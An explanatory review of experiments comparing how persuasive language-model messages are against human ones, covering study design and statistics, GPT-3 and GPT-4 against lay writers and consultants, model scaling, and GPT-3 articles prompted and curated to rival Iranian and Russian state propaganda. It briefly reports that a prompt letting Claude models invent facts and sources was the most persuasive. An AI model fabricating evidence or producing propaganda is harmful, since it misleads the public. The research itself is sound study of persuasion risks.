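# Experiments comparing the persuasiveness of AI and human messages

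## How researchers compare AI and human persuaders

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to write essays, answer questions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments to test whether a language model can change people's minds as well as a person can. In each experiment, a persuader, either a human or a language model, tries to shift a recipient's opinion, answer or behavior, and the researchers compare how far each kind of persuader moved people. The human persuaders have ranged from ordinary survey participants to professionals.

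Political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and some reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). A campaign that already has canvassers and advertisements needs to know whether a chatbot persuades better than they do, and it can't learn that from an experiment on the chatbot alone. Health agencies face a similar choice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research made public from January 2022 to October 2025, lists studies in which models drafted vaccination appeals, advice on quitting smoking and tweets about folic acid in pregnancy.

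People who worry about propaganda would be concerned even if AI and human persuaders were equally effective, because a model can work around the clock and hold thousands of conversations at once. In *Artificial Influence*, an early statement of this concern, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argued that persuasive power would shift towards whoever had the AI expertise, money and personal data to use such systems.

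### The basic design

Researchers recruit recipients, usually through an online survey company, and ask each one for an opinion, such as how strongly they support a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each recipient to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group, which gets no persuasive message on the issue. Afterwards, everyone answers the same question again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, so any difference between them at the end must come from the persuaders or from chance.

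Researchers include a control group because people's answers can change even when nobody argues with them. People forget which number they gave, or change their minds after thinking for a few minutes. Most researchers give the control group a neutral task that resembles the real one. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a non-political topic. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), control recipients read an informational text on an unrelated topic, while the others read paragraphs of argument.

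Asking recipients for their opinion before the message as well as after it makes the estimate of its effect more precise. People differ from one another far more than any message moves them. If support for a policy has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 30 points, an effect of 4 points is hard to detect. But most of that spread existed before the session, so researchers can use the earlier answers to remove it statistically. When the answers before and after correlate at 0.9, the unexplained spread falls from 30 points to about 13, and the study needs only about a fifth as many recipients for the same precision.

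Some methodologists object that the early question may put recipients on guard or lead them to repeat their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested this in six studies in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2021) and found large gains in precision with little or no bias. All six used convenience samples of fairly practiced survey-takers, a weakness that a later paper on *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out. The concern is smaller when comparing AI and human messages, because the same early question comes before both. It might shrink both effects, but there is no evident reason it would favor one side.

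Two further precautions matter more when one of the persuaders is a machine. Many researchers do not tell recipients which kind of persuader they have, so that people's feelings about AI don't affect the comparison. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the label separately in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by running two versions of their chatbot, one that introduced itself as a human and one that introduced itself as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from pasting in AI text.

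Researchers also count how many recipients drop out of each group. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if recipients stay, and a human partner may not be free right away and types slowly. If impatient people leave the human group more often than the AI group, the two groups are no longer alike. When dropout rates differ, researchers can check whether the result holds in the worst case. They remove the highest (or lowest) scores from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share of their recipients, then compare the groups again. The two resulting estimates form a range called Lee bounds.

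### A worked example

Suppose that all three groups start at an average of 50 on the 0–100 scale and end as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 51 | 1 | – |
| Human persuader | 50 | 55 | 5 | 4 |
| AI persuader | 50 | 58 | 8 | 7 |

The persuasive effect is the change in a group minus the change in the control condition. If the change is 5 percentage points (units on the scale) in the human group, 8 in the AI group and 1 in the control condition, the effect is 5 − 1 = 4 points for the humans and 8 − 1 = 7 for the AI. The AI advantage is the AI effect minus the human effect, 7 − 4 = 3 points, and it is negative when the humans do better.

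The control group's 1 point cancels out of that last subtraction, since (8 − 1) − (5 − 1) = 8 − 5. So an experiment with no control condition can still show which persuader did better. But it can't show whether either had much effect, and it gives no sound basis for a ratio of their effects.

Ratios can mislead even when a study has a control condition. In this example, the AI's effect is 7/4 = 1.75 times the human one, or "75% more persuasive". If the human group had moved by only 1.5 points and the AI group by 4.5, subtracting the control group's 1-point change would leave effects of 0.5 and 3.5. The AI's advantage would still be 3 points, but the AI would now be "seven times as persuasive". When the human effect is this small, chance can also change the ratio a lot. If the human effect had happened to be 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same AI would have been fourteen times as persuasive. Effects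 of 0.4 and 0.7 also give a ratio of 1.75, but the AI's advantage is only 0.3 points.

The James Lind Library, which explains how to test medical treatments fairly, warns that a relative effect can make a difference look more important than it is when the starting level is low. *Odds ratio, relative risk, absolute risk reduction* recommends the usual remedy for clinical trials, which is to report both a relative and an absolute measure.

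### What counts as persuasion

Most experiments measure an attitude on a scale. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, averaged three 0–100 questions about the same policy. Others report the share of recipients who agree. Chen and colleagues used five-point scales and then also recoded each answer as 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference. The two measures can diverge. A recipient who moves from 20 to 40 adds a good deal to the average attitude and nothing to the share agreeing, while one who moves from 49 to 51 does the reverse. Three percentage points on an attitude scale and three percentage points more people in favor are therefore different quantities, although both carry the same unit. (Reviewers who pool experiments with different scales convert the results into standard deviations first, most often as a statistic named Hedges' g.)

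In quiz experiments, researchers measure which answer the recipient picks. The persuader argues for one option, and the compliance rate is the share of answers in which recipients chose it. Because some options are plainly wrong, researchers can test whether persuaders talk people out of the correct answer.

Donations are a harder test of persuasion because recipients have to give up real money. In one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each recipient a £1 bonus and recorded what percentage they donated to charity.

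In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuaders that shift attitudes more also shift behavior more. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, they found practically no correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. Prompting the models to supply information increased their effect on attitudes but not on signing. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI's advantage over humans differs between attitudes and actions. But the results do mean that an advantage on an attitude scale is weak evidence of an advantage at raising money or getting signatures.

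Many studies skip all of these and instead ask people how persuasive, convincing or well argued a message seems, a measure called perceived effectiveness. It is easy to collect but a poor guide to actual change. Chen and colleagues object to OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model because the company rated the model's danger in political persuasion mainly on what raters thought of its messages, without measuring whether anyone's attitude changed.

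Part of the problem is that people find arguments for their own side persuasive, so they can rate a message highly even if it didn't change their opinion. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants who already favored a proposal gave higher ratings to the chatbot that argued for it, and critics preferred the critical chatbot. Changes in participants' opinions followed a substantially different pattern.

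Dillard, Weber and Vail, in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between ratings of perceived effectiveness and attitudes, which they took as support for using ratings to test messages. But that correlation shows whether people who rate a message higher are also more persuaded by it, while a comparison of AI and human texts needs to know whether the messages with higher ratings persuade more. In an invented example, two readers rate message A 8 and 4 out of 10, and their attitudes shift by 6 and 2 points. Two other readers rate message B 7 and 3, and their attitudes shift by 7 and 3 points. Across the four readers, ratings and attitude shifts have a correlation of .88. Yet message A has the higher average rating (6 against 5), even though message B produces the larger average shift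 (5 points against 4).

### Static messages and conversations

A static message is a fixed text that the recipient reads but cannot answer, while in a conversation the persuader responds to what the recipient writes. Most early studies used static messages because they are much easier to run. The human persuaders can write their texts weeks in advance, and hundreds of recipients can read each one. For a conversation, a human persuader has to be online when the recipient arrives.

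The format also changes which skills matter. The writer of a static message has time to draft and revise but must guess at the reader's doubts. In a live chat, the persuader can see those doubts but must reply within a minute or two, which suits a program that produces several paragraphs almost instantly. A result from one format may not hold in the other. Noels and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether conversation is more persuasive, even though it allows for answers to objections. Conversations with an AI clearly beat static AI messages in one large experiment but did no better in two others.

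Some experiments give the AI and human persuaders different formats. Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot that recipients could talk to with a video that they could only watch. This comparison makes sense for a campaign, which has to choose between such packages, but it cannot separate the effect of the persuader from that of the format. If the two are equally persuasive, one persuader may still have argued less well and been helped by a better format.

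### When an experiment finds no difference

Many comparisons find no significant difference between AI and human persuaders, but this does not show that the two are equally persuasive. Readers often assume that it does, and Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that about half of scientific papers make this mistake with their own non-significant results.

Researchers can avoid this by looking at the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of experiments if its assumptions hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the procedure over many uses, not the probability that the truth lies inside one particular interval.

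Whether the 3-point AI advantage in the worked example is statistically significant depends on the number of recipients. If the unexplained spread among recipients is 13 points, 400 recipients in each group give a 95% interval of 3 ± 1.8, or 1.2 to 4.8. This interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant. With 100 in each group, the interval is 3 ± 3.6, or −0.6 to 6.6, and the same difference is not significant. That result is consistent with no difference, but also with an AI advantage of 6 points, which is more than the entire effect of the human messages.

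Researchers need an interval for the difference between the AI and human effects to tell whether they differ, because comparing the two separate intervals by eye can mislead. In the larger version of the experiment, the interval for the human effect runs from 2.2 to 5.8 and the interval for the AI effect from 5.2 to 8.8. These overlap, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. Greenland and colleagues list taking overlap to mean no difference among the common misreadings of intervals.

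To show parity, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. Halsey calls this an equivalence test and notes that a 90% interval is the right one for it at the usual 5% level. Suppose the margin is 2 points either way and the AI comes out 0.4 points ahead. With 2,000 recipients in each group, the 90% interval is −0.3 to 1.1, which is inside the margin, so the researchers can say that the persuaders are equal for practical purposes. With 100 in each group, the interval is −2.6 to 3.4, which is too wide to show whether they are. A campaign in a very close race might care about a single point, and with a 1-point margin even the larger experiment falls just short of showing parity, because its interval extends to 1.1.

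## GPT-3 policy messages against messages by ordinary people

In autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could argue for a policy as well as ordinary Americans could. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 American recipients. The researchers preregistered all three, putting their research questions and method of analysis on record beforehand. The first experiment, with 1,203 recipients, concerned a smoking ban in public places, and the second, with 2,016, concerned an assault weapons ban. The third, with 1,610, covered four more policies but included no messages written by people.

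For the smoking ban, GPT-3 was prompted to try its best to write about 200 words that could persuade a reader to agree with a total ban, and it produced 50 messages. Fifty survey participants got the same instruction, with $100 promised to the writer of the most persuasive message. The researchers did not select these participants for skill, but they accepted only people who rated their support for the ban at 60 or more on a 0–100 scale. The second experiment worked the same way, except that the slightly newer GPT-3.5 wrote the AI messages and the target length was 250 words.

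Each recipient read one static message, which the survey software drew at random from the 50. Control recipients instead read a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. Another group read AI messages that other participants had picked as the most promising. Before and after reading, recipients answered five questions about the policy, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. They excluded people who scored above 95 before reading, because those scores could hardly rise.

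With 50 messages on each side, no single very good or very bad message could determine the result. Several later experiments had far fewer human messages, so their results depend more on who wrote them.

### How far the messages moved readers

Both kinds of message worked, and about equally well. The table gives points on the 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Policy | AI effect | Human effect | AI advantage |
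|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |

(The last figure is −0.52 rather than 1.81 − 2.35 = −0.54 because it comes from a separate estimate that excluded the control group.) Readers of AI and human messages also gave similar answers when asked how smart, compassionate and ethical the policies were.

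In the third experiment, GPT-3.5 argued for a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. Its messages moved recipients by 3.15 points on average (2.31 to 3.99), so the AI's effect was not limited to smoking or guns. But this experiment can't show whether messages written by people would have been more or less persuasive on those policies.

Democrats were easier to persuade than Republicans, whether the messages came from AI or people. In the first two experiments combined, the effect of the AI messages was about 5.2 points smaller for strong Republicans than for strong Democrats, and that of the human messages was about 3.9 points smaller. The average effects were 2 to 4 points, so strong Republicans can hardly have changed their views.

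Neither difference is significant, which alone is little evidence of parity, but the intervals are fairly narrow. The 90% intervals for an equivalence test run from about −1.3 to 1.8 points for the smoking ban and from −1.5 to 0.5 for the weapons ban, where positive numbers favor the AI. Both fit within a margin of 2 points either way. The average of the two differences, weighted by precision, is 0.3 points in the humans' favor, with a 95% interval from 1.3 points in the humans' favor to 0.7 in the AI's.

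A two-point difference is large, though, when the messages moved people by only 2 to 4 points. The data are compatible with an AI effect 60% larger than the human one on the smoking ban, and only about a quarter as large on the weapons ban. The AI messages were also nearly a fifth longer than the human ones in both experiments. If length helps, the AI messages had a small advantage but only matched the human ones.

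### What the Bayes factors mean

Bai and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, rather than an equivalence test. They report a Bayes factor in favor of no difference of 24.57 for the smoking ban and 22.74 for the weapons ban. A value of 25 means that the data were 25 times as probable if the AI and human messages had exactly equal effects as if their effects differed. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should end up about 96% sure that there is no difference.

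That sounds like much stronger evidence for parity than the intervals give, but the hypothesis that the messages differ predicts nothing until someone specifies how large the difference is likely to be. If the hypothesis allows for huge differences, it spreads its probability over many results that didn't occur, and a small observed difference then counts heavily against it.

If the possible differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, the curve needs a standard deviation of about 24 points to give a Bayes factor of 24.57 from the smoking ban results. Differences of 20 or 30 points would then be unremarkable, which is implausible for messages that moved readers by less than 4 points. With a more realistic standard deviation of 2 points, the Bayes factor is about 2.3 for the smoking ban and 2.4 for the weapons ban. Someone who started at even odds would then put the probability of no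 difference at about 70%. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a very large gap between GPT-3 and lay writers but only weak evidence against a gap of a point or two, so the confidence intervals are a better guide than the Bayes factors.

### How readers saw the authors

In the weapons ban experiment, the researchers asked recipients who had most likely written the message. The options included an adult, an expert on the topic, an intelligent adolescent and an AI program. Among readers of AI messages, 94.4% chose an option other than the AI program, compared with 94.7% among readers of human messages. ChatGPT had only just come out, and few people had reason to suspect that an AI had written the message. Recipients' feelings about AI can therefore have had little influence on the result.

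Readers have since become more suspicious that messages are by AI, but not obviously better at telling AI messages from human ones. In an experiment from late 2023 with messages by GPT-4 and by political consultants, more than 22% of those who read AI messages thought an AI had written them, but 25% of those who read only human messages thought the same of theirs. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), 31% of readers of unlabeled AI messages thought the author was an AI, 39% thought it was a human, and the rest were unsure.

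Most of Bai and colleagues' recipients thought both the AI and the human authors were human, but they rated them differently. On a 0–100 scale, they rated AI authors about 3.5 points higher on being well informed and logical. They rated human authors 7 points higher on anger and 9 points higher on vivid storytelling. They also rated human authors as more unique, but this difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of traits tested. Ratings of warmth, morality, authenticity and creativity did not differ significantly.

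The wording of the messages fits these impressions. The human messages used "I", "me" or "my" about once per message, while the AI messages almost never did. The AI messages also contained more long words and scored much higher on a computerized measure of formal, analytical language (83, against 59 for the human messages).

The researchers then looked for signs that the AI and human messages persuaded in different ways. They estimated that the AI gained about 0.4 points of attitude change relative to the humans because it seemed to use more facts and evidence, while the humans gained about 0.7 points relative to the AI because they seemed more original. If that is right, the messages tied because their different strengths happened to balance. But the researchers warn against reading much into this kind of analysis, because they randomly assigned the messages but not readers' impressions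 of the author, and readers may well see an author as more logical after being persuaded.

### Political consultants instead of lay writers

A tie with people competing for an expected $2 doesn't show that a model can match a professional. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight US political consultants to write messages and compared these with GPT-4's. They collected the data in late 2023 from 4,955 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, the claim that US elections are rigged, and the deportation of immigrants. A control group gave its opinions without reading a message.

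The researchers mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 persuades better when it adopts the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican. Overall, imitating the reader's own party did not help significantly, perhaps because readers could tell which party the model was imitating only 46% of the time. The table shows the AI's advantage over the consultants in points on a 0–100 scale, with asterisks marking differences significant at the 5% level.

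| The message argues that | GPT-4 without a role | GPT-4 as a member of the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| elections are rigged | 4.14* | 6.69* |
| deportations are a good solution | 3.39* | 4.88* |
| vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.27* | 5.94* |
| elections are not rigged | 0.86 | −1.58 |
| deportations are not a good solution | −0.07 | −1.13 |
| vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.49 | 1.15 |

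The first three positions are associated with the American right and the last three with the left. When it wasn't given a role, GPT-4 beat the consultants by an average of 4.6 points on the right-leaning positions and 0.8 points on the left-leaning ones. Its lead on deportations isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the results on the other two right-leaning positions are.

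The researchers had trouble recruiting conservative consultants, and all eight who took part were Democrats. The human messages for right-leaning positions therefore came from people who probably disagreed with those positions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into these messages and found that they were about as long as the others. But length is a crude measure of effort, and someone can work hard on an argument without knowing what would appeal to people on the other side. Bai and colleagues had avoided this problem by letting only supporters of a policy write in its favor.

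The left-leaning positions are therefore the fairer comparison, and on those GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive. In their survey, Noels and colleagues likewise describe the result as rough parity, with GPT-4 often ahead on right-leaning issues. The experiment used only three human messages per position, 18 in all, so a weak message from one consultant would make up a third of the human material for that position.

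The task may not have suited the consultants either. They had to write a single message of fewer than 200 words, whereas professionals are more used to slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals, and often develop their material in teams over weeks. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could match individual professionals at writing a short argument, but it didn't compare the model's messages with ones a campaign had drafted, discussed and tested before sending.

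### Larger and newer models

GPT-3 was soon out of date, but Bai and colleagues expected their results to hold for its successors. A year after the smoking ban experiment, they gave the same prompt to GPT-4 and found that it wrote in very similar language. They did not test their prediction by showing the new messages to readers.

In April 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* by Esin Durmus and colleagues, a direct test of successive models. They avoided hot-button issues and chose 28 topics, such as rules for space exploration and AI companions, on which they expected opinions to be less fixed. They wrote two opposing claims for each topic, 56 in all. For each claim, three survey participants wrote arguments of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and five Claude models also wrote arguments. Readers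 rated their support for each claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument.

Newer models did better than older ones of the same class. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, came closest to the human writers, who still had the highest average, though the gap was not significant. Anthropic described Opus as roughly as persuasive as humans, which slightly overstates the result because the company did not test for equivalence.

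The models' scores were averaged over four prompts, one of which allowed them to invent facts and sources. This deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, so honest arguments alone would probably have scored somewhat lower. Readers in the control group saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. Their answers don't show how far opinions about AI companions would have drifted without any argument, so the experiment compares the models with the human writers but gives no reliable persuasive effect for either.

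Chen and colleagues credit Anthropic with measuring actual changes in opinion but raise two other objections. First, people who took part more than once were much more common among the readers of human arguments than among the readers of AI arguments. If repeat participants respond differently, that alone could raise or lower the human score. Second, Anthropic compared averages across all the claims instead of comparing AI and human arguments for the same claim. If one group of readers happened to see more claims that were easy to defend, its persuader would look better than it was. Chen and colleagues don't show that either problem changed the result, but both make a narrow gap between Opus and the human writers hard to interpret.

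*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, which measured how a model's size affects its persuasiveness. The researchers tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans in April and May 2024. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are secret, but the researchers assumed that each had at least 300 billion parameters. Each participant in the AI and human groups read one message on one of ten policy issues, including border restrictions and assisted suicide.

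Messages from a model of average size moved recipients by 5.77 points on a 0–100 scale. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, and some with only 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the humans and the largest models. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly. According to the curve that fitted best, a model ten times the assumed size of the largest ones would move recipients less than 1 point further than they did.

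The human messages were harder to match here than in Bai and colleagues' experiments. Researchers had written them for an earlier study, which found them persuasive, while no one had tested the AI messages in advance. But there were only ten human messages, one for each issue, and only about 5% of recipients (roughly 1,300 people) saw one, so "not significantly more persuasive" is compatible with a modest difference in either direction. The result is still impressive for the AI, because dozens of untested messages performed comparably to ones already shown to persuade.

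To explain why greater model size stopped helping, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for length, readability, emotional and moral language, and task completion, meaning that a message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Only task completion predicted how persuasive a model was, and the largest models already had perfect scores on it. Once the researchers accounted for task completion, size no longer made a significant difference. They caution that some other quality that goes along with it could be responsible. But the pattern suggests that much of the improvement came from larger models being better able to write a coherent argument, and that once models could do this, there was less to gain from a single 200-word message.

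Newer AI messages have sometimes had larger effects. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI messages moved readers by an average of 9.74 points, several times as much as GPT-3's had. But that experiment included no human-written messages, and good ones on the same policies might have done just as well. Effects also depend heavily on the issue and on how researchers measure opinions.

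In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) compared static arguments by people with those of a newer model, GPT-4o mini, and found them about equally persuasive. But they had only 33 participants, so they could easily have missed a large difference. The large studies of static messages tested no models newer than early 2024, and found them about as persuasive as lay writers and researchers. We therefore can't tell from those studies whether the models of 2026 write more persuasive single messages than people do. In live text conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than both lay people and champion debaters.

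## GPT-3 articles against state propaganda, with and without human editing

The experiments described so far used human messages written for research. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) instead compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. The propaganda consisted of six English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert, probably state-backed campaigns from Iran or Russia. According to one article, the United States attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region. According to another, Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Several of the claims are false or debatable.

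The survey took place in December 2021, almost a year before Bai and colleagues' experiments, and 8,221 American adults completed it.

### How GPT-3 wrote its articles

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so for each topic the researchers gave it three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to imitate in style and structure. The prompt also included one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point. The researchers generated three articles per topic, 18 in all, because the same prompt produces a different text each time and a single one might be unusually good or bad. They screened the texts only for length, discarding any shorter than 686 characters or longer than 1,936 to keep them close to the human articles, which ran from 151 to 308 words.

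Goldstein and colleagues chose full articles over tweets and other short texts, which propagandists also post, because language models tended to get worse as a text got longer. They called this a relatively "hard case" for GPT-3, since a model that could match propagandists at this length should have little trouble with a tweet. GPT-3 did have difficulty with articles in 2021. One that Tom Stafford reprinted in a newsletter review of the paper put the death toll from US drone strikes at more than 10 people a day in one sentence and at seven a month and four a week in the next.

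For each topic, the researchers summed up the main point of the original article in a thesis statement. Each respondent first rated their agreement with the statements for four of the six topics without reading anything about them, and these answers served as the control. Respondents then read one article on each of the two remaining topics and rated those statements too. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed. Persuasive effects and AI advantages are in percentage points.

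| Articles | Agreement | Persuasive effect | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | – |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | −3.9 |
| GPT-3, without 2 articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 | −1.8 |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, best article per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 | 5.3 |

GPT-3's unedited articles had about five-sixths of the effect of the propagandists' articles, a statistically significant gap of 3.9 points. A few weak articles caused most of the gap, and the majority did about as well as the originals. The effects were similar across parties, age groups and levels of news consumption.

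### Why the effects are so large

The 23-point effect is much larger than the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues found, but the two experiments measured different things. Most people have some opinion on gun control, while few have one on Saudi funding for a border wall. Stafford points out that respondents read an article asserting a claim and then had to say whether they agreed with it. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might reasonably agree without holding the belief firmly or acting on it.

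This objection applies to both kinds of article, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it could make GPT-3's articles look closer in persuasiveness to the originals than they were. Suppose that 15 points of each effect came from people who repeated what they had just read. That would leave a deeper effect of 8 points for the originals and about 4 for GPT-3's articles. Bai and colleagues cite research suggesting that participants in online surveys don't usually change their answers to please the researchers. This addresses only part of Stafford's point, because a reader with no prior view can accept a claim without wanting to please anyone.

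Another concern Goldstein and colleagues raise is that some of the original articles made several points, so the researchers had to decide which was the main one. A wrong choice would have favored GPT-3, because its article argued for the point the survey asked about while the original argued for something else. They therefore also asked readers whether the articles were trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists. That standard was low, since only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy. The ratings also don't measure how persuasive the originals were on their other points.

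### Discarding bad articles and editing the prompt

Propagandists are unlikely to publish everything a model produces; they could at least select among its outputs, even without rewriting them. To imitate this, someone read all 18 articles and checked whether the title or the text made the intended claim. Excluding the two that did not raised agreement from 43.5% to 45.6%, and the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

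Each topic counts equally in the average, so removing two articles could raise it by 2.1 points only if those two scored about 19 points below the others on their topics. An average GPT-3 article had an effect of about that size, so the discarded ones probably persuaded hardly anyone. Careful reading was enough to find them, and the criterion depended only on the text, not on respondents' reactions. The paper reports no equivalence test, so the remaining gap of 1.8 points doesn't establish that the GPT-3 articles were as persuasive as the propaganda.

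The researchers also tried improving the prompt to simulate the help of a fluent English speaker. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, perhaps because its writers weren't native speakers. The researchers corrected the example articles and replaced the excerpt from the original with their own thesis statement. With this prompt, GPT-3 reached 46.4% even without curation, 1 point below the original propaganda. The researchers made both changes at once, so it's unclear which one helped. The new prompt also contained the statement that respondents would later rate, which may have made the articles match the survey question more closely without making them better propaganda.

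### The bias from picking winners

The highest figure, 52.7%, came from using the edited prompt and keeping only the best of the three articles on each topic. This is the only result in which GPT-3's articles were more persuasive than the original propaganda. It supports the conclusion of a policy brief by Goldstein and colleagues (2024), which describes articles made with human help as "just as persuasive or even more persuasive" than the originals.

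The "best" articles are the ones with the highest agreement in the survey. The paper's main text doesn't mention using a separate group of readers to choose them or correcting for the selection. If the same answers were used both to choose the articles and to score them, luck inflates the result. An article may rank first partly because its readers happened to be more inclined to agree, rather than because it is more persuasive.

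Suppose that three articles are equally persuasive and would each get 46% agreement if everyone in the country read them. Each goes to a limited sample, and chance moves the measured figure to either 42% or 50%, with equal probability. The best of the three will show 50% unless all three are unlucky, which happens one time in eight. On average, the winner's measured agreement is therefore

7/8 × 50 + 1/8 × 42 = 49%.

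Picking the winner seems to have raised agreement by 3 points, but new readers of the same article would again agree 46% of the time. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the relevant form as the difference between the chosen option's measured result and its true average.

The size of the bias in this experiment depends on the number of readers per article. If the respondents, who read two articles each, were divided evenly among the six originals and 36 GPT-3 articles, each article had about 390 readers. Luck would then add about 2 points to the highest-scoring of three equally good articles, or about 3 points if each had only 200 readers. The bias would be smaller if some articles really were better than others, because those would more often score highest on merit. Luck could account for perhaps half of the 5.3-point lead, but probably not all of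 it.

Stafford dismisses the comparison for a more basic reason: discarding the articles with the weakest results must raise the average of the rest. The survey included only one propaganda article per topic, so the researchers could not discard the weak ones. If it had included three per topic and the researchers had kept the best, the propaganda's score would have risen too.

Researchers can avoid the statistical problem by using half of the readers to select the GPT-3 articles and the other half to score them. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides a correction for cases in which the same data must be used for both. Either method would show how persuasive the selected articles really were, but the comparison would still be unfair to the propagandists.

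### Can people tell which message will work?

To choose the best article before publishing, a propagandist must either test the candidates on readers or rely on judgment. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could choose the articles themselves or crowdsource the choice, but their experiment doesn't show how well either would work.

Bai and colleagues tested human judgment of AI messages. In both of their experiments with human-written messages, 300 participants who supported the policy each read five AI messages, drawn at random from the 50, and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade someone. Other people then read the chosen messages. Because the participants chose before the recipients answered, they could not inflate the measured persuasiveness by picking messages that had scored well by luck.

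The chosen AI messages moved recipients by 5.04 points on the smoking ban and 2.35 on the assault weapons ban, on a 0–100 attitude scale. Across the two experiments, they moved attitudes 0.94 points more than unselected AI messages did (95% interval −0.01 to 1.88, p = .052). A gain of one point would be substantial, about two-fifths of an unselected message's effect, but the data are also just compatible with no gain. The chosen messages moved attitudes 0.56 points more than the human messages did, with an interval from −0.94 to 2.06, so the experiments don't show that chosen AI messages persuade better than lay writers' messages.

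Bai and colleagues add that laypeople seem to have limited ability to predict which political appeals will persuade. If so, a campaign that chooses messages by judgment will get only part of the gain it could get by testing them on readers. The 0.94-point shift on an attitude scale isn't directly comparable to Goldstein and colleagues' 52.7%, which is the share of people who agreed. But choosing by judgment is much closer to what a propagandist without a survey budget can do.

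### A propaganda site that switched to AI

A real propaganda operation began using AI in September 2023. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University had shown that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its fake journalists and steady supply of ordinary news made its fabricated stories look credible. One, about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress.

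Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied most of their stories word for word from other outlets, mainly the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, they used an AI to rewrite stories. One article included a notice crediting GPT-3, and others contained notes with instructions to the AI, such as taking a cynical tone about NATO or favoring Republicans. An editor who read the articles would have deleted these notes, so the operators apparently published at least some articles without the basic check that Goldstein and colleagues had simulated.

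Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch. Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

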